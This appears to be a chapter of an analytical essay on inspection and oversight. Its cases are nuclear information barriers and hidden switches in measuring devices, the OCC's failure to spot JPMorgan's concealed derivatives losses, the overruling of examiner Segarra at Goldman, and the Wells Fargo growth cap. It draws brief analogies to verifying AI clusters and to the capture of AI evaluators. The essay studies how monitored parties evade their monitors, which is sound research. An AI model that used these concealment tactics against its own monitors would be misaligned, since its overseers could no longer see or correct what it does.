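*Information barriers and authentication*, a 2001 Los Alamos paper, sets two criteria for an information barrier. No secret may reach the inspecting side, and that side must be convinced that the display accurately reflects what is in the container. Both parties would like to be the last to handle the device, but only one can be.

The host was in the stronger position. Shea wrote in 2001 that every device would have to be made in the country where it would be used, so the IAEA would depend on a machine built by the party it was inspecting. The IAEA would have been little better off bringing its own machine. Mayhew wrote in *Verification Is Possible* (2021) that the American or Russian authorities would have examined it by undisclosed methods, and could have rejected it without giving a reason or even returning it.

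The most serious threat to an inspector is a hidden switch in the measuring device that lets the host make a fake object pass. The device works correctly in every test, and the host then triggers the switch during the real inspection. Pitts notes in *Challenge Measurements for Authentication* (2009) that the barrier that keeps the inspector from seeing the data also hides the switch.

Random selection makes it risky to rig a device. Suppose the host builds ten copies, and the inspector picks one to use and four to take apart in a laboratory at home. If the host has rigged one copy, it has a 10 percent chance of getting that copy into use and a 40 percent chance of being caught. If it has rigged all ten, the inspector is certain to take home a rigged one. But these odds assume that the laboratory can recognise a rigged device. If it can't, the host can rig every copy the same way, and random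 selection doesn't help.

Joint inspection is meant to make such tricks easier to find. *Authentication and Certification Approaches for Information Barriers* (Tolk, 2007) recommends that inspectors read all the source code, compare the hardware with a trusted copy under X-rays and microscopes, and test the device thoroughly. Tolk warns, however, that performance tests will not detect a hidden switch. Inspectors are also allowed to test the device only on unclassified plutonium, which can be quite unlike the secret objects, and a switch could respond to that difference.

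Inspectors also have to do all this before the device measures anything secret. Tolk rules out taking a device away for random testing after that, since it might have retained secret information. So the inspector can never take apart the exact machine that produced the green light. Even before use, complete inspection may be impossible. *Warhead Verification with Neutron Beams and Electric Cryptography* (2026) says that nobody can yet fully inspect the tiny features of modern digital chips. The device it describes uses analog circuits instead. That device has distinguished highly enriched uranium from a depleted-uranium fake, but nobody has yet tried it on plutonium.

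In another proposal, *Improving Trust in Information Barriers through Separate Provisioning of Hardware and Firmware* (Brotz, Polack and colleagues, 2024), the host supplies the hardware that handles the secret data and the inspector supplies the program that runs on it. The inspector then knows what the program is supposed to do, but still has to trust the host's chips to run it as written.

The Los Alamos demonstration was meant to address both sides' worries. According to White, one of its two aims was to convince the Russians that an inspecting party could fully authenticate the device, and the open-mode samples and repeat measurement gave them some evidence of that. But the Americans made more progress on their own concerns. They certified the device for use at their facility, but only documented it "as if" Russia were going to authenticate it. *Security Theater in Future Arms Control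 Regimes* (2020) lists information barriers among the measures most at risk of providing little more than a feeling of security. That warning seems too harsh for a device that both sides have designed and taken apart together, but fair for one that the inspector has only watched.

### Why nobody applied it

In September 2001 the American energy secretary, Spencer Abraham, said that the attacks of 11 September might have made the initiative more important than ever. By November, Shea recalls, the two governments were close to agreeing on a model text. But on 16 September 2002 Abraham, his Russian counterpart and the IAEA's director-general announced, in a joint statement quoted by the Acronym Institute, that the working group had fulfilled its task. The two governments said their experts would soon discuss further three-way cooperation, but those meetings never happened. The new administrations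 had decided to "call it a success, and walk away", Shea wrote in a later conference abstract.

The decision was political. President George W. Bush's administration did not support the disarmament agenda that NPT members had adopted in 2000, which included the initiative, and Vladimir Putin's government was less interested than its predecessor. A separate agreement in 2000, under which the United States and Russia would each dispose of 34 tonnes of plutonium, had also drawn attention away from the initiative. Neither country had promised to submit any particular amount of material, so the IAEA had no commitment to hold them to. Mayhew thinks that calling the project a feasibility study made it too easy to abandon.

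The working group's final report said it had found "no technical problem" that would prevent the IAEA from doing the job. That was generous, since Shea had called authentication the IAEA's most challenging task a few months earlier. VCDNP's *Results and Lessons from the Trilateral Initiative* (2014) describes a seminar at which he still counted it as unresolved. The parties had worked out the method only for plutonium, and they had not agreed on who would pay or at what point plutonium could no longer be recovered for weapons. Mayhew believes the parties could probably have settled the remaining disputes with more time. But Shea says technical differences between the two countries had slowed the work, so the project was unfinished when the governments that wanted it left office.

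### What the later exercises added

American and Russian laboratories continued the work without the IAEA. According to *AVNG system objectives and concept*, scientists at Sarov, a Russian weapons centre, built a device that measured the initiative's three attributes, with a mass threshold of 2 kilograms, and showed it to a joint audience in June 2009. The device satisfied Russian security officials, but the IAEA would still have had to authenticate it.

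In 2007 Britain and Norway began the first joint research of this kind between a nuclear-weapon state and a non-nuclear one. In a 2009 exercise they swapped roles, with Norwegians playing the nuclear power and British experts inspecting it. A cobalt-60 source stood in for the plutonium. Norway and the United Kingdom (2010) reported that they had jointly designed an information barrier and that each had built a working one. Inspectors could ask the host to replace any module and give them the original to examine. After a measurement, however, they would not be allowed to examine the data-processing module, which is probably the part a cheating host would most want to alter.

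In a second exercise, in December 2010, Norwegians inspected a building at Britain's Atomic Weapons Establishment. Norway and the United Kingdom's *The United Kingdom-Norway Initiative* (2015) reports that, for security reasons, the hosts withheld the building's plans and would not discuss how the weapon containers were made. The inspectors could not tell whether the hosts could fool the radiation detector, and they left without a suitable inspection strategy. Even a completely trustworthy device would not have solved this, because the inspectors knew too little about the room and the container.

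The partners later tested their barrier on real plutonium at Dounreay in Scotland, with Euratom inspectors present. In 2015 they still called it a research tool and said using it in a real inspection would be challenging.

Some researchers want a comparable device for AI. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes equipment that would record an AI cluster's data traffic in a way both sides could trust, and mentions the NPT and the START arms-reduction treaties as possible models. But an AI inspector would have less to measure. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025) points out that permitted and prohibited computations leave no physical traces that an inspector could tell apart, whereas plutonium gives off the same gamma rays whatever its owner declares.

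### What a green light is worth

A yes-or-no answer lets an inspector check objects that the host would otherwise never allow anyone to measure. The answer is not secret, so the inspector may also keep a record of it.

But a green light shows only that a container holds more plutonium than the threshold. A thousand green lights at the Los Alamos threshold would show that the containers held more than half a tonne in total, even if the host said they held four tonnes. At the Sarov threshold, they would show more than two tonnes. Raising the threshold narrows the gap between the confirmed and declared amounts, but brings the public threshold closer to the secret mass.

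A red light is also hard to interpret, because it could mean that the host has cheated or that the equipment has failed, and the barrier hides the data that would show which. The builders of the first two American prototypes spent a lot of time looking for the causes of intermittent faults that appeared only in secure mode, when they could not see any diagnostic information.

The IAEA intended to rely on the lights only temporarily. Under the scheme Shea describes, each container would go into a closed conversion plant after a pass-or-fail check, and the plutonium would come out in a form that was no longer secret, which inspectors could measure in the ordinary way. In 2001 he expected it to take about 20 years to process the 34 tonnes on each side and use them up in reactors.

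## JPMorgan Chase and the trading losses its examiners missed

IAEA inspectors can enter only the American facilities that the government lists for them, but American bank examiners face no such limit. The U.S. Code's *Appointment of examiners; examination of member banks, State banks, and trust companies* gives them power "to make a thorough examination of all the affairs of the bank" and to question its officers under oath. They examine banks as often as the Comptroller of the Currency thinks necessary.

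The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), a bureau of the Treasury, supervises nationally chartered banks and keeps resident examiners at the largest ones. In 2012 it had about 65 staff inside JPMorgan Chase, the largest bank in the United States. According to the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations' *JPMorgan Chase Whale Trades* (2013), they carried out about 60 examinations a year, each lasting three to six weeks, and monitored the bank's internal reports in between.

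After an examination, the OCC writes to the bank's managers. The letter may recommend improvements, which the bank can decline, or list "matters requiring attention", which the bank must correct. Examiners also score the bank from 1 (best) to 5 on its capital, assets, management, earnings, liquidity and sensitivity to market risk. *Unsafe or Unsound Practices, Matters Requiring Attention* (2026), by the OCC and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), sets out stronger measures against unsafe or unsound practices. The OCC can fine the bank or order it to stop, and the FDIC can end its deposit insurance.

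Supervisors keep the scores and letters secret, partly because depositors who heard that examiners were worried might rush to withdraw their money. The OCC can publish its report on a bank that ignores its recommendations, but the Federal Reserve's text of the statute requires 90 days' notice to the bank. This secrecy also makes it hard for outsiders to judge the examiners. The Treasury Office of Inspector General's *OCC Needs to Strengthen Supervision of Trading Activities* (2014) is an audit of the OCC's work at JPMorgan, but the published version omits pages of detail, including the findings of a 2010 examination that the Senate subcommittee had already described in public.

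### The portfolio

The losses came from JPMorgan's Chief Investment Office, which invested about $350 billion of deposits that the bank did not need for lending. In 2006 the office got approval to trade credit derivatives, contracts that work like insurance on companies' debts. The buyer pays a regular premium, and the seller covers the loss if a company defaults. The office called its collection of these contracts the Synthetic Credit Portfolio.

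JPMorgan described the portfolio as a hedge because the insurance would pay out when the bank's borrowers were in trouble. But the bank could not produce documents showing which loans the portfolio protected or how well. In late 2011 the traders made about $400 million on a $1 billion bet that paid off when American Airlines went bankrupt, although the bet did not protect any loans to the airline. During 2011 the portfolio's net notional value, roughly the amount of debt insured after opposite positions cancel out, grew from $4 billion to $51 billion.

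In December 2011 the bank told the office to reduce its risk-weighted assets, a measure that helps determine how much capital a bank must hold. Banks usually do this by selling risky assets. The traders had calculated that selling enough to lower the measure by $10 billion would cost $516 million, so they instead sold new insurance to offset the insurance they had already bought. By the end of March 2012 the portfolio had grown to $157 billion, and on balance it now lost money when companies' credit worsened, so it would have added to the bank's losses in a crisis.

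The portfolio's trades were so large that they moved market prices, and rival traders nicknamed the person behind them the "London Whale". On 6 April, Bloomberg and the *Wall Street Journal* reported that the trader worked for JPMorgan. The bank calculated at the time that the portfolio had lost about $719 million by the end of March. It lost at least $6.2 billion over the whole year.

### What the bank did not show

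The investment office did not name the portfolio in any of the lists it gave the OCC from 2007 onwards. The first explicit mention came in a routine risk report on 27 January 2012, when the portfolio had already lost nearly $100 million. The office had also renamed and regrouped its investments several times, which made them hard to follow. Ina Drew, who ran the office, said it did so for business reasons.

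As the losses began, the bank's regular reports to the OCC became less informative. A monthly management report arrived in January without its usual section on the investment office, which had started a separate report but did not send it to the OCC. The OCC did not receive the monthly valuation reports for February and March. It did receive profit reports, but these combined the portfolio's results with others, so an examiner could not see its losses.

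The OCC sometimes got missing information by asking for it. On 13 April it requested the missing valuation reports and received them the same day. It had more difficulty earlier in the year, when JPMorgan's separate investment bank stopped sending its daily profit figures. Jamie Dimon, the chief executive, had stopped the reports because he thought they gave the OCC too much information, but the examiners thought the email system was faulty. The bank also cited leaks of its data, for which the OCC was not responsible. According to the OCC, Dimon raised his voice in anger when he learned that the bank's finance chief had agreed to resume the reports. The interruption lasted less than a week.

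The bank's answers about the portfolio itself were often far from its own records.

| Date in 2012 | What the bank told the OCC | What the bank's records showed |
|---|---|---|
| 31 January | The trading book would shrink | The traders had proposed buying more, and expected to lose another $300 million |
| 16 April | The portfolio lost $580 million in the first quarter | It lost $719 million in the quarter, and $1.25 billion by 13 April |
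| 4 May | Losses were about $1.6 billion | Losses were about $2.3 billion |
| 9 May | The valuations were correct | Trading partners had disputed them, by up to $690 million at the peak |

John Wilmot, the investment office's finance chief, gave the January assurance. He later said he had meant only that risk-weighted assets would fall, and that he had not known how the traders planned to reduce them.

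Even the bank's own records greatly understated the losses, so an examiner who had received every profit report on time would still have been misled. Dealers quote a range of prices for a credit derivative, and the traders had normally valued theirs near the middle of that range. From late January they chose more favourable prices. By 16 March they had reported losses of $161 million for the year, when midpoint prices would have shown losses of $593 million. In July the bank added $660 million to its first-quarter losses.

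### The halved risk figure

Value at risk is an estimate of the daily loss that a set of investments should exceed only rarely, such as one day in 20. In January 2012 the portfolio pushed the investment office and the whole bank over their value-at-risk limits for four days. Analysts in the office argued that the existing model exaggerated the risk, and the bank quickly approved a new one. The reported risk fell by about half overnight, which ended the breach.

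The bank did not lower the office's limit to match, so the traders could take roughly twice as much risk as before without exceeding it. In April JPMorgan told investors that the office's value at risk for the first quarter was $67 million. In May it went back to the old model, which put the figure at $129 million. It had found that the new model depended on manual data entry and had errors in its formulas.

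JPMorgan should have obtained the OCC's approval for the model and did not. But it did tell the OCC, in routine emails, about the breach, the new model and an expected 44 percent fall in the office's reported risk. It mentioned the model change again at a meeting on 1 March, and the OCC's notes record no questions about it.

### Warnings the examiners already had

In December 2010, after examining the investment office, the OCC told Drew to document its investment policies and portfolio decisions. According to an OCC email, she "sternly" discussed the findings with the lead examiner for 45 minutes and said there was little need for more limits, controls or reports. Drew remembered it as a good two-way discussion. In her written reply, she promised better records for the office's largest portfolio but left out the one that contained the credit derivatives, and the OCC did not notice. The OCC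 should have checked on the bank's progress by December 2011, but put this off until the autumn of 2012.

In the first half of 2011, the office also exceeded its stress limits eight times, once for seven weeks. These limits cap the losses it could suffer in an imagined crisis. The bank's reports attributed all eight breaches to its "synthetic credit" book. The OCC asked why they had happened, but the bank gave no details and the OCC did not press further. The examiners also learned of the $400 million gain that autumn but did not ask how a unit that invested spare deposits had made it.

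From January to April 2012 the office exceeded its risk limits and loss warning levels more than 330 times. The bank reported these breaches to the OCC as they happened, but the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations found no evidence that the OCC analysed them. In March the OCC received an internal audit report that mentioned a plan to expand the derivatives book to at least $47 billion. An examiner dismissed it as out of date because Wilmot had already told him the book would shrink.

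After the press reports, an examiner asked about one limit that the office had been exceeding for 71 days and was over by 1,074 percent. The office's chief market risk officer replied that the office would soon have a more sensible limit. The OCC accepted this and recorded the whole matter as closed on 23 April. Two days later, the OCC received a weekly summary showing losses of $1.4 billion, but the examiner who usually read it was on holiday and nobody called the bank.

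Part of the problem was how the OCC used its staff. The ten-person team that covered trading spent most of its time on the investment bank and considered the investment office low-risk. Nobody with expertise in derivatives joined the work on the office until about April. The OCC had examiners with that expertise in London, where the traders worked, but did not ask them to examine the office. The OCC had 65 people in the building, so it lacked attention and expertise more than access.

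### How the bank and the OCC explained it

The Los Angeles Times (2013) reported that JPMorgan had admitted flawed trading strategies and lapses in oversight, and that its board had halved Dimon's pay for 2012. Dimon denied misleading shareholders. A bank official said that if regulators left the April briefing comfortable, "we probably gave them reason to be comfortable." The bank said it had believed the traders' valuations were honest until June, when its investigators listened to recorded phone calls.

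The OCC finished an internal review in October 2012 but did not publish it. The Senate report quotes the review's description of the portfolio as "obscure but not hidden". The review criticised the investment office for not being forthcoming, but found that examiners had missed the danger despite having reports that could have revealed it. It advised examiners to read reports from individual trading desks, investigate unusually large gains and set deadlines for corrections.

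It is harder to settle whether the bank meant to deceive its supervisor. One examiner said the bank had "lied to" and "deceived" the OCC about the valuations, but the OCC concluded that the bank had not deliberately tried to mislead it. Much of the evidence about the bank's behaviour in meetings comes from OCC staff, who had their own failures to explain. Four former bank employees in London refused to be interviewed by the Senate investigators. The emails and recorded calls are stronger evidence, especially about the false valuations.

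The Treasury Office of Inspector General thought the OCC might have limited the losses by responding earlier and more strongly. This seems right, because the traders added $40 billion of new positions in March, after two months of warnings. The office also found that the bank moved the positions at the end of each month to a subsidiary that the Federal Reserve regulated, and that OCC examiners did not know whether the Federal Reserve reviewed these transfers.

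### Three weeks of profit

In July 2012 the OCC lowered its rating of JPMorgan's management. It sent six letters that year containing 20 matters requiring attention, and in January 2013 it issued a cease-and-desist order with the bank's consent. In September 2013 it fined the bank $300 million. Fines from the Federal Reserve, the Securities and Exchange Commission and Britain's Financial Conduct Authority brought the total to about $920 million, and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission added $100 million in October. Together, the fines came to less than 6 percent of JPMorgan's $17.9 billion profit that year.

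In the deterrence condition, p × d × F ≥ g, the chance of an inspection (p) was close to 1 because the examiners worked in the bank. Nobody has measured what the bank gained by hiding the portfolio from them (g). If the gain was the $400 million from the American Airlines bet, then with total fines (F) of $1.02 billion, deterrence would have required about a 39 percent chance of detecting the concealment (d). If the OCC's $300 million had been the only fine, even certain detection would not have deterred the bank. Journalists exposed the trades before the examiners did, so d was very low.

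That value of g is probably too high, since the bank might have made the same bet even with the OCC watching. The trading losses were also about six times the fines, so the bank as a whole had a strong reason to want the problem found early. The traders who hid the losses had different incentives and did not have to pay the bank's fines.

### Who decides what an examiner sees

Examiners now have less freedom to make demands like the one they sent Drew in 2010. Under a rule in force since 2 November 2026, summarised in the OCC's *Unsafe or Unsound Practices and Matters Requiring Attention* (2026), they may issue a matter requiring attention only if the bank has broken a banking law, or if its practice is imprudent and has caused, or is reasonably likely to cause, material financial harm. For lesser weaknesses, they can offer only an informal observation, which the bank may ignore.

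The OCC and FDIC want examiners to put material financial risks ahead of policies and documentation. Opponents of their rule argued that poor policies can be an early sign of financial trouble, and the agencies replied that this did not match their experience. JPMorgan's investment office is a counterexample. Examiners told it to improve its record-keeping in 2010, and it lost $6.2 billion in 2012. Examiners might still be able to justify the same demand today, because the rule sets a lower threshold for riskier and more complex banks. But the 2010 demand did little good, since nobody checked whether the bank had complied.

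The current Comptroller, Jonathan Gould, is limiting the days examiners can spend at banks, as Sanneh reported in *OCC's Gould limiting examiner time at banks* (2026). Bank regulators also plan to restrict how highly sensitive data is sent and stored, and to review some of it on site instead, according to Sanneh's *Regulators tighten handling of sensitive exam data* (2026). The data restrictions should reduce leaks, but examiners with fewer files and fewer days at the bank could find it harder to notice that something is missing.

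In 2012 the OCC rarely looked at individual trades and had no data on them unless it made a specific request, which examiners could hardly do for a portfolio they did not know about. Otherwise it relied on the bank's own reports, in which the bank decided which results to combine and what to call them. When the OCC asked in May for a full set of positions, it received a list of 60,000 in a format it could not analyse. The examiners had an unlimited legal right of access, but this did not give them the portfolio's size or losses, because the bank chose how to present the information.

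## Goldman Sachs and the examiner who was overruled

JPMorgan Chase's examiners never worked out what its investment office was doing. In the same months of 2012, Carmen Segarra, an examiner at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York (the New York Fed), reached a firm conclusion about Goldman Sachs, but the New York Fed rejected it and dismissed her. The New York Fed, a regional arm of the US central bank, supervised four of the country's six largest banking groups.

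Her case drew attention to regulatory capture, which Marketplace's *Avoiding the ‘regulatory capture’ trap* (2014) describes as the excessive influence of companies over the people who are supposed to oversee them. Even without a bribe, an examiner may go easy on a bank because she hopes for a better-paid job there or wants to stay on good terms with people she sees every day. Examiners also depend on bankers to explain what the figures mean, and a banker who feels attacked may explain less.

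Examiners also fear being wrong about a firm that is hard to understand and appears to be doing well. At a hearing in November 2014, published as the Senate Banking Committee's *Improving Financial Institution Supervision* (2015), Senator Sherrod Brown quoted a Federal Reserve supervisor on a bank that was earning $4 billion to $5 billion a quarter before the financial crisis. With that much money coming in, the supervisor said, "it is very hard to challenge." Banning examiners from taking jobs at banks would not reduce this fear.

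### What David Beim found

In 2009 William Dudley, the New York Fed's president, asked David Beim, a finance professor at Columbia University and former investment banker, to find out why the bank had missed the dangers that led to the financial crisis. According to the news organisation ProPublica, Beim could ask anyone anything, on condition that the results stayed secret. Eight senior officials worked with him, and they interviewed dozens of employees. Beim later told the senators that the report was largely the New York Fed staff's own description of the institution.

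The 27-page report described managers who wanted consensus and put findings through so many layers of review that they lost most of their force. Examiners were afraid of making a mistake or contradicting a superior. Some employees complained that the teams managing relations with a bank controlled other examiners' access to it and deferred to its managers. One supervisor said, "Within three weeks on the job, I saw the capture set in." Senior officials asked Beim to remove that remark, and he refused.

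Beim advised the New York Fed to hire expert examiners who would ask awkward questions, even if some turned out to be "disruptive personalities". He also wanted annual staff appraisals to reward people for speaking up and contradicting their managers.

Interviews like these cannot measure how often managers softened a finding, and people explaining a disaster may blame the culture rather than their own judgement. But the staff were criticising their employer in a document that nobody expected to publish, so they had little reason to exaggerate. The document became public only in 2011, when a commission set up by Congress released it with hundreds of other papers.

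### The examination of Goldman Sachs

The New York Fed reorganised its supervision that year, partly on Beim's advice, and began placing specialists permanently inside the largest banks. Segarra, a lawyer with more than 13 years' experience helping banks comply with rules, joined on 31 October 2011 and went to Goldman Sachs. She was to find out whether the bank had a firm-wide policy on conflicts of interest as of 1 November.

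Goldman had a record of such conflicts. It advised the energy company El Paso on its sale to Kinder Morgan while owning a $4 billion stake in Kinder Morgan. Goldman was supposed to help El Paso get a high price, but its stake gave it a reason to prefer a low one. Its lead banker for El Paso also had about $340,000 of his own money invested in Kinder Morgan. According to ProPublica, Segarra and her colleagues learned of his investment from press reports, although they had been asking Goldman about the deal for months.

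Segarra's bosses told her to judge Goldman against SR 08-8, a 2008 Federal Reserve letter on how large banks should manage compliance across the firm. Goldman executives told the examiners that "there is no one policy per se". The bank took months to send her the policies of its six divisions. Two divisions had adopted theirs only in December 2011, after the date she was examining, and another had not finished its own.

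In April 2012 the executives said they gave bankers no definition of a conflict of interest. They wanted bankers to refer doubtful deals to a central group instead of deciding for themselves. That is a reasonable way to keep the decision away from people with money at stake, but bankers have to recognise a possible conflict before they can refer it.

Segarra compared Goldman with Morgan Stanley, a similar firm. ProPublica reported that Morgan Stanley had a single global policy that defined conflicts, assigned responsibilities and gave 20 examples. On 21 March she presented her conclusion to the specialists stationed at other large banks. They agreed, according to Segarra and another examiner who was there. A summary sheet from the meeting recommended lowering Goldman's rating for policies and procedures from "satisfactory" to "fair".

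### Pressure to change the finding

Michael Silva, who led the New York Fed's team at Goldman, had helped Beim with his study. In May a colleague told him that Goldman's code of conduct, published on its website, had a section on conflicts of interest. Silva wrote to Segarra that her claim that Goldman had no conflicts policy at all was debatable or simply incorrect. The code covered employees' personal investments but not conflicts arising from the firm's own deals. Two compliance experts who had worked as bank examiners told ProPublica that the code would not meet the Federal Reserve's guidance.

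Segarra had been secretly recording meetings, including the one in which Silva and his deputy spent about 40 minutes trying to change her mind. Silva asked why they couldn't say that Goldman had "basic pieces of a policy" and had to improve it dramatically. Segarra refused, but she offered to go through the evidence with anyone and said her superiors could overrule her once she had submitted her finding. Silva dismissed her about a week later, on 23 May. He said the New York Fed had lost confidence in her ability not to substitute her own judgement for everyone else's.

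Silva's wording would still have criticized Goldman, and it was easier to defend, since anyone could answer "no policy" by pointing to the website. Segarra might have avoided some of the argument by always saying that Goldman had no firm-wide policy that met the guidance, which was what her evidence supported. But her offer was fair. If her superiors had overruled her after she submitted the finding, the files would have contained both views, whereas changing it first would have left no record in them that the examiner disagreed.

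### The committee and the court

The New York Fed (2014) said it had dismissed Segarra entirely because of her performance. It pointed out that she had never been an examiner before and had demanded $7 million to settle her complaint. It also said that senior members of the team had taken her concerns seriously and escalated them, and that employees could also contact an ethics office, a hotline or an ombudsman.

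Goldman said that it had long had a comprehensive approach to conflicts of interest and that Segarra had interviewed there unsuccessfully three times, though she remembered four. Goldman may have meant to suggest that she held a grudge, but her applications are also slight evidence against the idea that wanting to work at a bank makes an examiner lenient.

At the Senate hearing, Dudley disclosed that the Federal Reserve's Operating Committee had also considered the matter and concluded that Goldman did have a policy. He thought the useful question was whether the policy was a good one. The committee had about 20 members from across the Federal Reserve, five of them from New York. Dudley presented this joint decision-making as a safeguard against capture, because no regional Reserve Bank could settle an important matter alone.

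He did not explain what evidence the committee had used. Segarra never appeared before it, and the Federal Reserve would not tell ProPublica when the committee decided or whether it had seen her documents.

Segarra sued in October 2013. The New York Fed asked the court to remove parts of her complaint from public view because they contained confidential supervisory information. District judge Abrams (2014) dismissed the suit, *Segarra v. Federal Reserve Bank*, without deciding why Segarra had lost her job or whether Goldman had followed the guidance. The whistleblower law she relied on protects employees who report a possible violation of a "law or regulation", among other kinds of wrongdoing, but SR 08-8 only advised banks on what they "should" do. Refusing to change a finding also did not count as providing information under that law.

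In *Segarra v. Federal Reserve Bank of N.Y.* (2015), the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Second Circuit upheld the dismissal of the examiner's lawsuit. An examiner who finds that a bank has ignored the Federal Reserve's guidance may therefore have less protection than one who finds it has broken a regulation, even if the first problem is more serious.

### What the recordings can show

Segarra made about 46 hours of recordings. Dudley complained that the public had heard roughly ten minutes of them and that he could not listen to the rest. The extracts are good evidence that Silva pressed her to change her conclusion before she submitted it. She sometimes cut people off in them, which lends some support to colleagues who found her abrasive, although another former examiner called her "a breath of fresh air".

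The recordings cover one team at one bank over a few months, and Segarra chose when to record. They cannot show how often supervisors elsewhere softened findings. She also had no evidence that Goldman was involved in her dismissal.

They also make it harder to describe Silva as a captured official. In January 2012 Goldman agreed, for a fee of about $40 million, to hold some of the Spanish bank Santander's shares in its Brazilian subsidiary for a few years, which reduced the capital Santander needed. Silva called the deal "legal but shady" and wanted to challenge it. He told Segarra that the New York Fed's general counsel had "reined me in" because he didn't want the Fed to claim powers it lacked. In a later argument with Segarra over the conflicts policy, Silva said he had lost credibility over Santander and was about to lose again. Fear of the Fed's own lawyers seems to explain his behaviour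 at least as well as loyalty to Goldman does.

Dudley told the senators that the lawyers had found the Santander deal legal and that Spain's central bank had not objected. He said the New York Fed had also made Goldman correct any impression that the Fed had approved the deal.

After a meeting with Goldman about Santander, one examiner worried that hard questions would discourage the bank from volunteering information in future. Goldman was legally obliged to answer the New York Fed's questions, but examiners can ask only about what they already suspect, as JPMorgan's examiners had found. An AI evaluator who needs a developer's permission for the next visit has even more reason to worry about asking hard questions.

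Robert Hockett, a Cornell law professor who had worked at the New York Fed, told the senators he had not seen capture there. But he had never worked in supervision, and he had heard several stories much like Segarra's from staff in New York and Washington. His evidence is second-hand, but it suggests her experience was not unique.

### Do examiners favour future employers?

Beim thought the revolving door, the movement of staff between regulators and the firms they regulate, was near the centre of the problem. He noted that Silva had later joined GE Capital, which Silva had not supervised. Earlier in the same hearing, Dudley had said the term did not fit the New York Fed, because its supervision staff had an average tenure of more than nine years. Long tenure is weak evidence against capture, because an examiner may hope for a job at a bank throughout that time.

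In *Inconsistent Regulators* (2014), Agarwal, Lucca, Seru and Trebbi looked for the effect in a larger sample, using a rule under which federal and state examiners take turns at the same American banks on a fixed schedule. Federal examiners lowered banks' ratings about twice as often as state examiners. The study found little evidence that state examiners were lenient because they wanted jobs at banks, and more evidence for explanations based on concern for the local economy and differences in the agencies' resources.

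Lucca, Seru and Trebbi traced the careers of American bank regulators in *The Revolving Door and Worker Flows in Banking Regulation* (2014). More regulators left for private employers when enforcement was intense, which is hard to explain if banks were mainly rewarding leniency. They suggest that strict enforcement makes knowledge of the rules more valuable. That could create a different bad incentive, because regulators who expect to sell their knowledge may prefer complicated rules.

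deHaan, Kedia and colleagues (2015), in *The Revolving Door and the SEC's Enforcement Outcomes*, followed 336 lawyers at the Securities and Exchange Commission through 284 accounting cases from 1990 to 2007. Overall, the prospect of private work went with tougher enforcement, as if the lawyers were demonstrating their skill, although the study also found conditions in which it went with leniency. *From Revolving Doors to Regulatory Capture?* (Tabakovic and Wollmann, 2018) found the opposite among American patent examiners, who granted more patents to the firms that later hired them.

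This difference may be partly due to who is likely to hire these officials later. A law firm loses nothing if a lawyer it later hires was hard on another firm's client, and may be impressed, but a patent applicant loses directly when an examiner rejects its application. Bank examiners who hope to join a bank they supervise are more like the patent examiners, so the reassuring results for lawyers may not apply to them.

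### Remedies

The New York Fed moves examiners to another bank every three to five years. This should limit friendships with bankers, but examiners take some of their knowledge of the bank with them when they leave. Rotation would not have helped Segarra, who had been at Goldman for less than seven months, and Silva was also new to bank supervision. *Inconsistent Regulators*, which looks at alternating examinations, suggests that a second set of examiners can judge the same bank more harshly, but those examiners also worked for a different agency.

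In 2014 senior examiners had a one-year cooling-off period before they could work for a bank they had supervised, while those below a certain rank could join one immediately. Beim wanted to bar all bank supervisors from joining any bank for three years, so that people would have to choose between banking and regulation. Norbert Michel of the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, objected that the government would have to pay competent people a great deal to accept this, and that they would then have jobs for life and little reason to care. Beim proposed better training and performance-based pay in reply. If examiners respond to job prospects as the SEC's lawyers generally did, a long ban could also remove one of their reasons to be tough.

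Segarra's case shows how review by a separate team can fail to correct for supervisors' closeness to one bank. The specialists from other banks heard her evidence and agreed with her, but the Operating Committee overruled her without ever hearing from her. Beim told the senators that the Federal Reserve needed more independent thinkers, not more vetting.

Hockett proposed a department whose job would be to disagree and whose head would rank equally with the other senior officials. The New York Fed already had several routes for dissent, and since Beim's report it had made speaking up part of annual appraisals. After Segarra's recordings became public, the Federal Reserve's Board ordered two reviews of whether examiners' views reached the top. The Board's inspector general reported in 2016 that employees' willingness to speak up varied between regional Reserve Banks, and even between teams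 at the same bank, and that managers' behaviour was a major reason. A hotline is unlikely to help much if an examiner's manager punishes disagreement.

Segarra's offer to Silva suggests a less demanding safeguard. An examiner could submit a finding unchanged, and anyone who overruled it would have to attach written reasons. Senior officials could still correct a mistaken examiner, and an inspector general could later check who had been right.

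Segarra had hundreds of pages of Goldman's documents and had questioned its executives in person. The New York Fed rejected her finding, so Goldman never had to contest it.

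## Wells Fargo: a limit on growth as a penalty a large bank could feel

Wells Fargo had clearly done wrong, whereas Goldman Sachs's supervisors disagreed about whether it had broken the guidance at all. Wells Fargo employees had opened accounts that customers had not asked for, and the bank eventually admitted to fraud. The hard part was finding a penalty that would change a bank with $1.95 trillion in assets without hurting its customers.

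Regulators could not credibly threaten to close Wells Fargo, because millions of households and businesses would have had to move their money at once. Prosecutors have a similar problem. In 2013 Eric Holder, then US attorney general, told senators that some banks had become so large that they were difficult to prosecute, because criminal charges might damage the economy.

Fines are safer for the public, but a large bank can absorb them. In April 2018 Wells Fargo (2018) announced it would pay $1 billion in penalties to two regulators. It still earned $4.7 billion in the first quarter of that year, so the penalties cost it two or three weeks' earnings.

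### The misconduct

Wells Fargo managers gave branch employees sales targets that many could not meet honestly. Employees opened roughly 1.5 million accounts without customers' permission between 2011 and 2015, according to *The Federal Reserve Imposes Limits on a National Bank's Growth*, a note by the law firm WBK. In September 2016 two federal agencies and the Los Angeles city attorney fined the bank $185 million. Investigators later found abuses in its mortgage and car-loan businesses. According to McGraw Hill's *After the Scandal* (2025), the bank paid $3 billion in 2020 to settle criminal and civil charges.

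The OCC supervised the bank throughout these years. Its own 2017 review found that examiners had raised about 700 whistleblower complaints with managers in January 2010 but had not followed them up. As at JPMorgan, journalists exposed the problem before the supervisor acted.

### How the cap worked

The Federal Reserve supervised the parent company, Wells Fargo & Company. On 2 February 2018, Janet Yellen's last day as chair, it barred the company from growing beyond its size at the end of 2017. The company could still take deposits and make loans. The Federal Reserve's *Responding to widespread consumer abuses and compliance breakdowns by Wells Fargo* (2018) explained that the company had pursued growth without managing its risks, which had kept serious problems from reaching its directors. The company agreed to replace four directors within the year.

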